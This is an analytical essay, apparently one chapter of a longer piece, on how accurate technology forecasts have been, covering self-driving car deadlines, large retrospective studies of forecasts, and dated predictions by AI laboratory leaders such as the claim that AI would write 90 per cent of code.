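Musk often made his dates conditional on regulators, and in April 2020 he called their approval "the big unknown". This is a weaker excuse than the fusion researchers' lack of money, because Tesla's software still needed a driver to watch it when each of those five deadlines passed. Approval alone would not have produced a driverless car. Meanwhile, Waymo got permission to carry passengers without a driver.

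These dates were also partly sales promises, because Tesla was selling a package called "Full Self-Driving". Investors sued in 2023, alleging that Musk had misled them about the timetable. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 after Tesla's lawyers argued that his statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism rather than forecasts.

Musk has done better on other subjects. In 2019 he predicted that Tesla would start making its Model Y by the summer of 2020, according to a list of 151 of his predictions about the company compiled by the vendor Hudson Labs (2026). Production began in January 2020. Engineers already knew how to build a car factory, but nobody knew what it would take to make a car drive itself everywhere.

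### Other insiders

Musk was unusually persistent, but other insiders also named dates that proved too early.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, August 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | Missed: Nissan was selling only driver assistance |
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | Self-driving cars common enough that his son needs no driving test | About September 2019 | Missed |
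| Baidu, December 2015 | Self-driving vehicles on the road, then mass production | 2018 and 2020 | Shuttle buses in 2018, paid driverless taxi rides in 2022 |
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without a steering wheel, in volume, for ride-hailing | 2021 | Missed: Ford's self-driving partner closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars | September 2021 | Missed: Lyft agreed to sell its self-driving unit in April 2021 |

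Nissan, Ford and Baidu were announcing company plans, and Zimmer, Lyft's president, made his claim in an essay about the future of transport. Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, gave a target at most. He told a TED audience that his eleven-year-old son was due to take a driving test in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure this didn't happen. ITPro presented this as an unqualified prediction in its headline, *Self-driving cars will be on the roads by 2020*.

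Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who described Maes's talk on uploading, keeps a list of 20 predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by 2025, and by his count none had come true by January 2026. Brooks doesn't count a taxi as driverless if it sometimes needs remote help, so a less strict judge might say that some of the predictions came true late. Like the collection of early AI dates, the list leaves out most people in the field.

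Urmson later gave a better forecast. Insurance Thought Leadership's *When Will the Driverless Car Arrive?* reports that, as head of the start-up Aurora, he expected self-driving services in certain communities within five years. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, less than five years after Aurora was founded in 2017. Urmson still had a company to promote, but this time he predicted a service in a few places rather than a change in how everyone travels.

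### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. He had worked in robotics for 42 years but wasn't building driverless cars. In January 2026 he concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well and had been a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had probably thought them very pessimistic.

The form of Brooks's predictions about cars makes it easier for him to score well. Of the 18 in his table, 17 give only a "no earlier than" year or say that the event won't happen in his lifetime, which he takes to mean before 2050. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early, so a very pessimistic forecaster would rarely be wrong. The remaining prediction also has a latest date. It says that a major city will ban human drivers from some district by 2031, and Brooks now thinks it is in grave danger of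 failing.

The main dispute is over Brooks's prediction that no self-driving taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He did not count his prediction as wrong, because people sometimes help the cars remotely and Waymo is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops.

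Some readers think this is too lenient. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one commenter defended Brooks by saying the prediction had always been about Level 5. Another replied that Brooks's text specifies Level 4, and Brooks does write that Level 4 was implicit in 2018.

The complaint is largely justified. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, after seven years of grading, Brooks (2025) changed his rules by adding a category for events that seem to have happened sooner than he predicted but in a form nobody had expected. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agreed to count remotely assisted taxis when grading one prediction, that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He expects to be right whether or not they count. He did not agree to count them for the 2032 prediction, which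 would be wrong if he did.

Even so, his 50-city forecast looks likely to hold, since Waymo would have to more than triple its 15 cities by the end of 2027 to prove him wrong. His shorter-range judgment of Tesla was worse. In January 2026 he wrote that its planned taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment", but Tesla began carrying passengers in it in Austin that September.

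### A joke date for London

At a *Wired* event in London in 2013, someone asked Brad Templeton, who had advised Google's car project, when robotaxis would arrive in the city. He answered 22 June 2026. He explains in *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* that the exact day was a joke but that he based the date on his real predictions at the time. As the date approached, he noted that three companies were waiting for regulators to let them start.

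Chan (2026) supports the general picture. It found the British company Wayve testing in London that February, with Waymo and China's Baidu also planning to join government trials in the spring. But the companies were still waiting for approval to carry passengers, and at the end of October Hong still described London as a future market for Waymo. If the first service opens by mid-2027, Templeton's prediction will be off by no more than a year over a thirteen-year horizon. That would be remarkably good, but it is only one date, and Templeton publicised it once it looked accurate.

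### A crowd of generalists

From July 2017 to August 2018, the forecasting company Good Judgment and researchers at the Wharton School ran a challenge on the future of cars. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde report in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* that nearly 1,600 people made almost 12,000 forecasts. Anyone could join, so the participants were volunteers rather than a team of superforecasters.

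Nine of the 17 questions were about electric cars and eight about autonomous ones. The questions about autonomous cars included whether Uber would settle a lawsuit over trade secrets, whether Congress would relax safety rules for cars without controls, and how many accidents California would record. All 17 closed within about a year.

The crowd favoured the correct answer before the question closed in 15 of 17 cases. Forecasters could keep updating until the deadline, which made this easier, and the crowd had the right answer from the start in only five cases. It began optimistic on six of the eight questions about autonomous cars. In January 2018 it gave a 90 per cent chance of fewer than ten accident reports in California in the first half of the year, and there were 26. It also expected California to issue at least one permit for testing without a driver by July, but the state issued none.

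Three forecasting questions concerned companies' plans for autonomous cars. General Motors intended to test in New York City, Audi was developing a Level 3 system for traffic jams, and Waymo was preparing a driverless service in Arizona. The table compares the crowd's forecasts with those of a hypothetical reader who gave each plan a 90 per cent chance. It uses Brier scores on the same scale as before, where lower is better.

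| Plan | Happened by the deadline? | Trusting reader | Crowd's early forecast | Crowd's late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors tests in New York | No | 90% | 70% | About 0% |
| Audi sells its traffic-jam system | No | 90% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Waymo opens a driverless service | Yes | 90% | 75% | 15% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The crowd beat the trusting reader at both stages, but its late forecasts were worse than its early ones because it had stopped believing Waymo. The Waymo result depends on a generous definition. The organisers counted a service limited to people in Waymo's trial programme, and they would have allowed an employee in the car outside the driver's seat. If they had required a driverless service that anyone could use, the answer would have been no, because Waymo didn't offer one until 2020. The crowd's late forecasts would then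 have averaged about 0.01.

Generalists were also right to doubt a Tesla production target. Within three months, nearly all of them had concluded that the company would deliver fewer than 50,000 Model 3 cars by July 2018, and it delivered 28,394. In this small sample, forecasters did well by doubting company plans and checking how close each company was to carrying them out. Nobody in the challenge forecast the year driverless taxis would become common, so the results don't show whether generalists would have predicted long-range dates more accurately than the industry.

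### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is the largest American robotaxi service. It started the year in five cities and says it now provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week. The date a service opens in a city can be ambiguous. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) describes a gradual opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early September to people who had signed up. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives 14 October as the date from which anyone in San Diego or Tampa could hail a car.

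People still help the cars. Waymo's remote staff look at the camera images and give an instruction, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, but they don't steer. Gig workers close doors that passengers have left open. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions while waiting for an answer.

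Brooks wrote in January 2026 that remote help was believed to be needed every few miles. State data suggest it is much rarer. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance over 33.3 million miles in California between July and September. That is one stop every 206 miles, or about four per hundred rides, and at that rate the car does nearly all of the driving. The count may leave out help given while a car was moving, so the true rate could be higher.

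Tesla runs taxis without staff on board in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, but its cars in the San Francisco area still have a safety driver. By October, its taxis had driven about 3.3 million unsupervised miles, a tenth of what Waymo drove in California in a single quarter. But Tesla is growing quickly, and by early December it had registered 1,958 driverless vehicles in Texas, more than Waymo had there a month earlier. Privately owned Teslas still need a driver who pays attention.

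Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs vehicles without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August. In China, Baidu reported passing 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, close to Waymo's scale at the time. Cruise, an early American leader, suspended its service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, closed it the following year.

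None of this proves that the business is profitable. Alphabet's division for experimental companies, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Hubbard also found that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger.

### From one ride to a service

Google began testing self-driving cars in 2009. In 2015 it let a blind man ride alone through Austin in a car with no driver. Such cars opened to the public five years later in the Phoenix suburbs, and almost four years after that in San Francisco. Someone who saw the 2015 ride might reasonably have thought the problem was nearly solved.

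A demonstration needs far less reliability than a service does. Waymo provided about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026. If one ride in a thousand failed seriously, there would be 51 serious failures a day, but the same car would complete a single demonstration 999 times out of 1,000. In his 2017 TED talk, Musk said that a car that worked 99.9 per cent of the time would not be safe to sleep in, yet he predicted that people would be sleeping in theirs within about two years.

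The errors are therefore larger for broader claims. In the table, "at least" means that the event had not happened by late 2026.

| Milestone | Arrival | Forecast | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted driving on highways | 2015 | Musk, 2014: 2015 | 0 |
| First public driverless service in a mapped area | 2020 | Urmson, at Aurora: within five years | Within his range |
| Baidu's paid driverless taxis | 2022 | Baidu, 2015: 2018 | +4 years, or 0 if shuttle buses count |
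| Tesla taxis without staff on board | 2026 | Musk, 2019: 2020 | +6 years |
| Taxi service throughout much of a major US city | 2024, with remote help | Brooks, 2018: no earlier than 2032 | −8 years or more, or still open |
| Most Lyft rides driverless | Not yet | Zimmer, 2016: 2021 | At least +5 years |
| Self-driving cars common enough to replace the driving test | Not yet | Urmson, 2015: 2019 | At least +7 years |
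| Driverless operation anywhere | Not yet | Musk, 2015: 2017 | At least +9 years |

Self-driving cars arrived years later and in a narrower form than most insiders had promised. Insiders had described cars that people would own and could send anywhere, but the first to arrive were company-owned taxis that work in certain cities and occasionally need a person's help. A generalist who had dismissed every insider's date because of Musk's record would have been right about privately owned cars and too pessimistic about taxis.

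Even a single company can be more reliable about small promises than large ones, as Waymo's recent targets show. It planned to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did so. In February 2026, when it operated in six metropolitan areas, it said that new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had added about nine, all in the United States.

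## Studies of hundreds of forecasts across many technologies

Forecasts of fusion power, assemblers and driverless cars became famous partly because the technologies were late. A technology that arrives ahead of its forecast gives people no missed deadline to joke about, and they soon forget that anyone expected it later. A list of well-known predictions will therefore over-represent those that were too early, even if forecasters err equally in both directions. Suppose that of 300 forecasts, 100 come true on time, 100 are too early and 100 are too late. If journalists retell half of the ones that were too early and a tenth of the others, 50 of the 70 remembered forecasts, or 71 per cent, will have been too early, compared with a third of all the forecasts.

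Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that writers who think long-range forecasting works cite a few old predictions that look prescient, while skeptics cite a few that failed badly. A fairer method is to take documents containing many forecasts and grade every forecast that is specific enough. Several researchers have done this, but few checked whether predicted dates were too early more often than too late, and even fewer checked whether insiders did worse than other people.

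### Forecasts for a fixed year

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45 of the hundred forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The experts rated the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and of computers throughout business highly. They gave their worst ratings to the forecasts of human hibernation and of mining with nuclear explosives.

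Muehlhauser (2016) concludes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that Kahn and Wiener probably expected at least 90 of the hundred innovations to come true, twice as many as did. He points out that they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of such estimates, and that they gave even some of the 25 innovations on a separate "less likely" list a chance of about five in six. Kahn and Wiener were professional futurists who did not build any of these technologies, so outsiders can be this overconfident too.

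Accuracy varied widely by field. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, compared with less than about half in each of the other eight fields.

Every item on the list had the same deadline, so the study could not identify forecasts that predicted an innovation too late. An innovation that appeared in 1975 counted as a success even if Kahn and Wiener had not expected it until the 1990s. The missed forecasts were all too early, unless the event never happens. The economist John Kay (1998) addresses part of this gap in *The future is not what it used to be*. He argues that anyone in 1966 who projected past trends forward would have expected too much change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life, as the Hudson Institute did, and too little only in electronics.

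Military forecasts have done better on a similar test. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of ground forces in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists graded them from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The average was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for forecasts about sensors, communications, command and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for those about guns, missiles, armour and vehicles. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, presented the overall figure to NATO as evidence that long-term forecasts can guide research spending.

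The standard for success was fairly low. A technology counted if anyone, in any country, had demonstrated a working system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally by 2020. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' qualifications, so a statement that a weapon was possible if research went well became a prediction that it would exist. Like Albright, they could not detect forecasts that gave too late a date. They admit they did not look for technologies that arrived but that nobody had predicted.

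Their study provides no evidence about insiders either. The predictions came from a novel by an army intelligence officer, a news magazine, a think-tank report, a scholar's book and an army planning project. Kott and Perconti decided it would be unfair to compare these sources, since a novelist mainly tries to entertain.

### A rule that penalises both kinds of error

Analysts at the Tauri Group, an American defence contractor, used a stricter rule. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event came early or late by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

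The choice of rule makes a large difference. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as a success, but it fails under the 30 per cent rule because the weapon appeared before 2013.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, applied the rule to about 300 technology forecasts. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39 per cent of the forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14 per cent of the longer ones did. Forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate than the rest. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies.

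The same analysts then enlarged the collection for the US Defense Department. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion. But the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate, and much of the variation in accuracy looked random.

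Muehlhauser then commissioned a study of forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. For this study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from space technology to world population. Mullins could establish the outcomes of 435 of the 761 forecasts that were specific enough to grade. Of those 435, 152 (35 per cent) had succeeded. On this evidence, technology is not unusually hard to predict, since 37 per cent of technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 41 per cent for population and 18 per cent for the economy.

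The success rate in this study did not fall with longer horizons. It was 34 per cent at ten years and 36 per cent beyond twenty. The rule gives distant forecasts a wider window, eighteen years for a thirty-year forecast and six for a ten-year one. But Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found a steep decline, so the two results conflict. The subjects of the forecasts may explain some of the conflict, because more than two-thirds of those that Mullins checked were not about technology.

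The table shows the results for each method with more than ten forecasts. A positive signed error again means that the forecast was too early.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful | Events with a known date | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% | 52 | +0.6 years |
| Non-numerical trends | 37 | 41% | 25 | −0.4 years |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 63 | −1.4 years |
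| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 64 | −0.8 years |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 19 | −6.3 years |

### Early and late errors

Fye et al. and Mullins both concluded that forecasters are as likely to name a date that is too late as one that is too early. In the later study, the 236 events with a known date came about a year sooner than forecast on average, a slight lean in the opposite direction from the famous cases.

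This is good evidence against the idea that forecasters are always too early, but it leaves out a large group of failures. About 187 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis had no actual date to compare with the predicted one. Some of these predicted that things would stay as they were, so "too early" doesn't apply to them. But a forecast of a new invention that hasn't appeared was either too early or wrong about the invention being possible, so it should count as optimistic. Leaving out such forecasts makes forecasters look too cautious, although censoring usually makes them look too optimistic.

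Mullins also excluded twelve forecasts as outliers because their errors exceeded 23 years. The analysis seems to describe all twelve as too early. If they were, putting them back with an error of only 23 years each would change the average from one year too late to about two months too early:

(236 × −0.98 + 12 × 23) ÷ 248 ≈ +0.2 years

When predicted events happen, they seem to come early about as often as late, but many predicted events don't happen within the period studied. Someone who hears a date today can't know which group the forecast belongs to, so looking only at the events that happened makes forecasts seem more reliable than they are.

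### Whether insiders do worse

Expert opinion did worst of the methods in the table. Its success rate was below the 21 per cent that Mullins calculated for a random guess, though the difference could be due to chance. Mullins nevertheless concluded that all the methods were better than guessing. The test doesn't support this, because Mullins checked only whether any method was significantly worse than a guess. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, doesn't find its model of random guessing convincing.

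The poor result for experts comes almost entirely from one study, published by RAND in 1964, which supplied 60 of the 61 expert forecasts. Many of those forecasts were also hard to grade. The experts expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. They predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that was good only at chess would count.

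These experts seem to have expected many things that didn't happen while being too cautious about several that did. In the 19 cases where the event happened, it came an average of six years earlier than they had forecast. The events in the other two-thirds of their forecasts didn't happen.

Two of the documents in the study came from a clear insider, the American space agency NASA. In *Outlook for Space*, which extrapolated numerical trends, 19 of 28 forecasts succeeded. In the other, which used trends without numbers, 15 of 37 did. Across both documents, 52 per cent of forecasts succeeded, against 35 per cent for the whole collection. NASA may have chosen easier questions, and most of the forecasts in *Outlook for Space* needed a fair amount of interpretation. Still, an organisation that builds a technology can apparently forecast it well when it works from measured progress.

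Some older evidence suggests that expertise makes little difference to accuracy. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. The mislabelled column behind Armstrong and Sotala's similar finding about AI doesn't affect Wise's result.

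The most direct evidence about insiders' optimism comes from Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002), which used two large surveys about future technology, from Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. Participants rated their own expertise on each subject, and those who gave themselves the top rating were more optimistic than the less specialised. Within this top group, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. Tichy attributes the experts' optimism to their involvement in the work and to their underestimating how hard it is to turn an invention into a product that people adopt.

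One would expect this pattern if having something to sell affected people's forecasts. But Tichy compared experts' forecasts with one another, not with what eventually happened. If the less specialised participants were too pessimistic, the top experts could have been closer to the truth. The surveys therefore justify some suspicion of insiders' predicted dates, but they do not show how many years to add to them.

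Informal scorekeepers have sometimes found the opposite. The programmer Dan Luu graded well-known futurists and found that one of them, Patrick Dixon, was right 10 per cent of the time. He rated people from the software industry, such as Bill Gates and the engineer Steve Yegge, far above all the futurists. The blog Cold Takes reports that the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half their long-range predictions right, and Robert Heinlein about 35 per cent. These figures are hard to compare because each person chose what to predict, and someone who makes only safe predictions can easily score well.

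That problem affects nearly all the studies. Muehlhauser looked for a large collection of varied long-range forecasts that avoided it and several other flaws, and found none. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were and often had little reason to expect that anyone would check their forecasts. They also rarely answered the same questions. To find out whether insiders are worse forecasters than generalists, researchers would have to give both groups the same precisely worded questions and wait for the outcomes.

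### Mass production and single machines

Insiders have also expected too little of their own technologies. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* describes forecasts as generally too optimistic, but lists mobile phones and computers as exceptions that surprised even some of the people who developed them. Ken Olsen, who led the computer maker DEC, doubted that people needed computers at home. In *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007) found that systems for integrating factory operations fell short of expectations in the 1980s, but that manufacturers adopted the internet much faster than forecast in the 1990s.

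Solar panels and batteries are the usual modern examples of excessive caution. Both became much cheaper in the 2010s than many energy specialists had expected. Companies make them in enormous numbers, and the cost of such products often follows a pattern called Wright's law, after an aircraft engineer who described it in the 1930s. Each time the total number ever made doubles, the cost falls by roughly the same percentage:

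cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Here *r* is the fall in cost each time total production doubles. Suppose *r* is 20 per cent and total production doubles every two years. After twenty years, or ten doublings, the product costs 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of its original cost. A forecaster who knows *r* but expects production to double only every five years will allow for four doublings and predict 41 per cent. That forecast is almost four times too high, even though it uses the correct value of *r*.

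This mistake is easy to make because falling costs and growing production reinforce each other. Cheaper solar panels attract more buyers, factories make more panels, and the added experience lowers the cost again. Albright describes a similar loop in computing, where lower costs let more people experiment and contribute improvements. He thinks this is why forecasters did so well on computers, since the trends were already visible in 1967. Forecasters who treat the number of buyers as fixed, or assume that growth will soon slow, tend to be too pessimistic. Forecasts can also be too optimistic if production grows more slowly than expected.

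Small repeated steps are also forgiving. If one manufacturer's new process fails, another's may work, and the average cost keeps falling.

Fusion reactors have none of these advantages. Each large machine takes a decade or more to build, so engineers can learn from only a few in a career, and a single failure can delay everything after it. Also, a stage expected to take six years can finish at most six years early, but it can easily finish twelve years late, as laser ignition did. If planners add up the most likely duration of each stage, the date they predict for the whole project will therefore usually be too early.

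No study in this group tests that explanation directly. The results of Albright and of Kott and Perconti fit part of it, because in both studies forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those about physical machines. But Fye and colleagues found good accuracy for robots as well as computers, and accuracy alone can't show whether one kind of forecast runs late and the other early. Solar panels and robots are both physical objects, so how often engineers can repeat a step and measure the result seems to matter more than whether a technology is physical.

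Predictions that a technology is far off need evidence, just as optimistic ones do. *Overconfident Pessimism* criticises scientists who say that nobody can predict when a technology will arrive and then insist that it must be many decades away. If they know so little about the date, they can't rule out an early one.

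## Dated claims by leaders of AI laboratories

Most of the large studies couldn't separate insiders' predictions from everyone else's. Predictions by leaders of AI laboratories can be tested more directly, because they are made in public and often have deadlines of a year or two. It is still hard to choose which predictions to count.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 claims by 30 people, including six by Elon Musk. Only two were too pessimistic. Because the list includes only misses, it can't show how often anyone was right. It includes a forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, even though the forecast's central date is 2028. Keenable graded it on an early date to which Legg had given only a small chance.

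The table below lists claims made in 2024 or 2025 by companies that train advanced AI models, or by the heads of those companies. Each claim concerns an event that outsiders could in principle check and has a deadline no later than the end of 2026. These criteria admit both correct and incorrect predictions. Most of the claims appear in a yearly collection by the blogger jessicata, who prefers specific, near-term predictions. The table is only a sample, since leaders have made many other claims.

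| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce and change what companies produce | 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code | June to September 2025 | Missed on most readings |
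| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all of the code | March 2026 | Not reached, but hedged |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, April 2025 | AI writes most of the code for Meta's work on AI agents | April to October 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything", by next year "for sure" | 2026 | Not met |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI, 2025 | AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | 2026 | Not met |
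| Sam Altman, October 2025 | An "intern-level AI research assistant" is "plausible" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measures |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI can make "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Met and exceeded |

Six of the claims have a fairly clear outcome if the two that run to the end of December count as misses. Two were hits and four were misses, including two by Musk.

This tally depends on how one treats hedged claims. People tend to give credit for a hedged claim that comes true and excuse one that doesn't. Altman called the research intern only plausible, and Amodei said only that AI may write nearly all code within a year. The tally is two hits in seven if both statements count as forecasts and one in five if both are left out.

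jessicata also graded eleven predictions about 2025, from a wider group that included commentators and sceptics. Eight of them expected too much of AI. She warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to be those who expect AI to be impressive. One of the eleven was her own, and she had expected too little. She had doubted that AI would solve certain easy word puzzles, and blamed her mistake on underestimating models that reason step by step.

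### Claims met on time or early

OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was a significant discovery, even though a mathematician guided the search. OpenAI was therefore right about small discoveries but too cautious about significant ones by more than a year, partly because it gave a year by which it was confident rather than its median estimate.

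It is less certain that the research intern prediction came true, because OpenAI judged the result itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. But running time measures how much researchers use the agents, not how good the work is.

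OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Over the latest six months, however, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The agents still count as interns under the company's definition, because interns work under direction, though an employer who expected an intern to work alone for three days might disagree.

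Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information in July that he would choose the company's latest model over a human research intern for most tasks. He is well placed to know, but he is also another employee judging his own company's model.

Outside evidence is better for a 2025 prediction by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, measures how long a person takes to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives this figure as about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that.

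By this measure, Schrittwieser's milestone arrived about three months early. The measure is generous, because most employers wouldn't leave a model that fails half the time to work alone for a day. OpenAI's record of interventions supports the same conclusion. Schrittwieser didn't run a laboratory, so his claim isn't in the table, but it suggests that laboratory researchers can forecast well when they extend a measured trend.

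### AI writing 90 per cent of the code

Asked about jobs at a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei said of a world where AI writes 90 per cent of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said programmers would still decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it, so a verdict on his prediction can depend heavily on what is counted.

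*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) analysed contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub with a program trained to recognise AI-written code. It estimated that AI was already writing about 30 per cent of new Python functions from the United States by December 2024. At Anthropic, however, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code that engineers merged into the company's shared codebase before the release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. If Amodei meant his own company, he was predicting that Claude would go from writing this small share to writing almost all of its code in half a year.

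The deadline passed in September 2025. That month Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range too wide to show whether the prediction had come true. In October he told another chief executive, Marc Benioff, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. News reports repeated the claim without this qualification.

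*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, checked the claim at about that time, using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. It put the AI-written share of merged code at around 50 per cent across the company, and about 90 per cent on a minority of teams. The share was probably nearer 90 per cent than 50 if it included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts run once and thrown away.

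In 2026, Anthropic published a more careful estimate that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May. Its leaders had been estimating 90 per cent or more, which Anthropic says included scripts and experimental code. The lower figure may be too low, because the system that credits lines to Claude has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company's figure was 90 per cent by November.

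Progress elsewhere was slower. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* gives three figures for Google, and Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) dates the last to April 2026. The software analytics firm DX asks developers at its client companies how much of their code AI writes without major human rewriting. Its reports, DX (2025) and DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), show that this share rose sharply in the spring of 2026. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) asked more than 15,000 professional developers around the world a similar question.

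| Where | What was counted | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged code | Low single digits before February 2025; about 50% in October 2025; over 80% in May 2026 |
| Google | New code, which engineers then review | 25% in October 2024; 50% in autumn 2025; 75% in April 2026 |
| DX's client companies | Developers' own estimates | 22% in late 2025; 27% in early 2026; 52% in spring 2026 |
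| Developers surveyed by JetBrains | Code written entirely by agents, by their own estimate | 47% in May to July 2026 |

The surveys give rough figures. DX says its figure estimates how much work developers hand to AI, not how many lines AI writes, and warns that some developers may exaggerate because their employers reward AI use. In the JetBrains survey, only about 22 per cent of developers had agents write more than 80 per cent of their code. Still, both surveys indicate that AI wrote about half of professional code by the middle of 2026. In January, Fortune (2026) had put the figure for most businesses at 20 to 40 per cent.

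Measured from 10 September 2025, the last day of Amodei's range, his error depends on the reading as follows.

| Reading of "the code" | At the deadline | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | Met, or nearly | About 0 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Perhaps close | Uncertain, possibly a few months |
| Merged code at Anthropic | Missed | About +9 to +14 months |
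| All professional code | Missed by a wide margin | At least +10 months |

The third row assumes that Anthropic's November figure refers to merged code. If it is another of the leaders' broader estimates, merged code may have reached 90 per cent after November, or may not have reached it yet.

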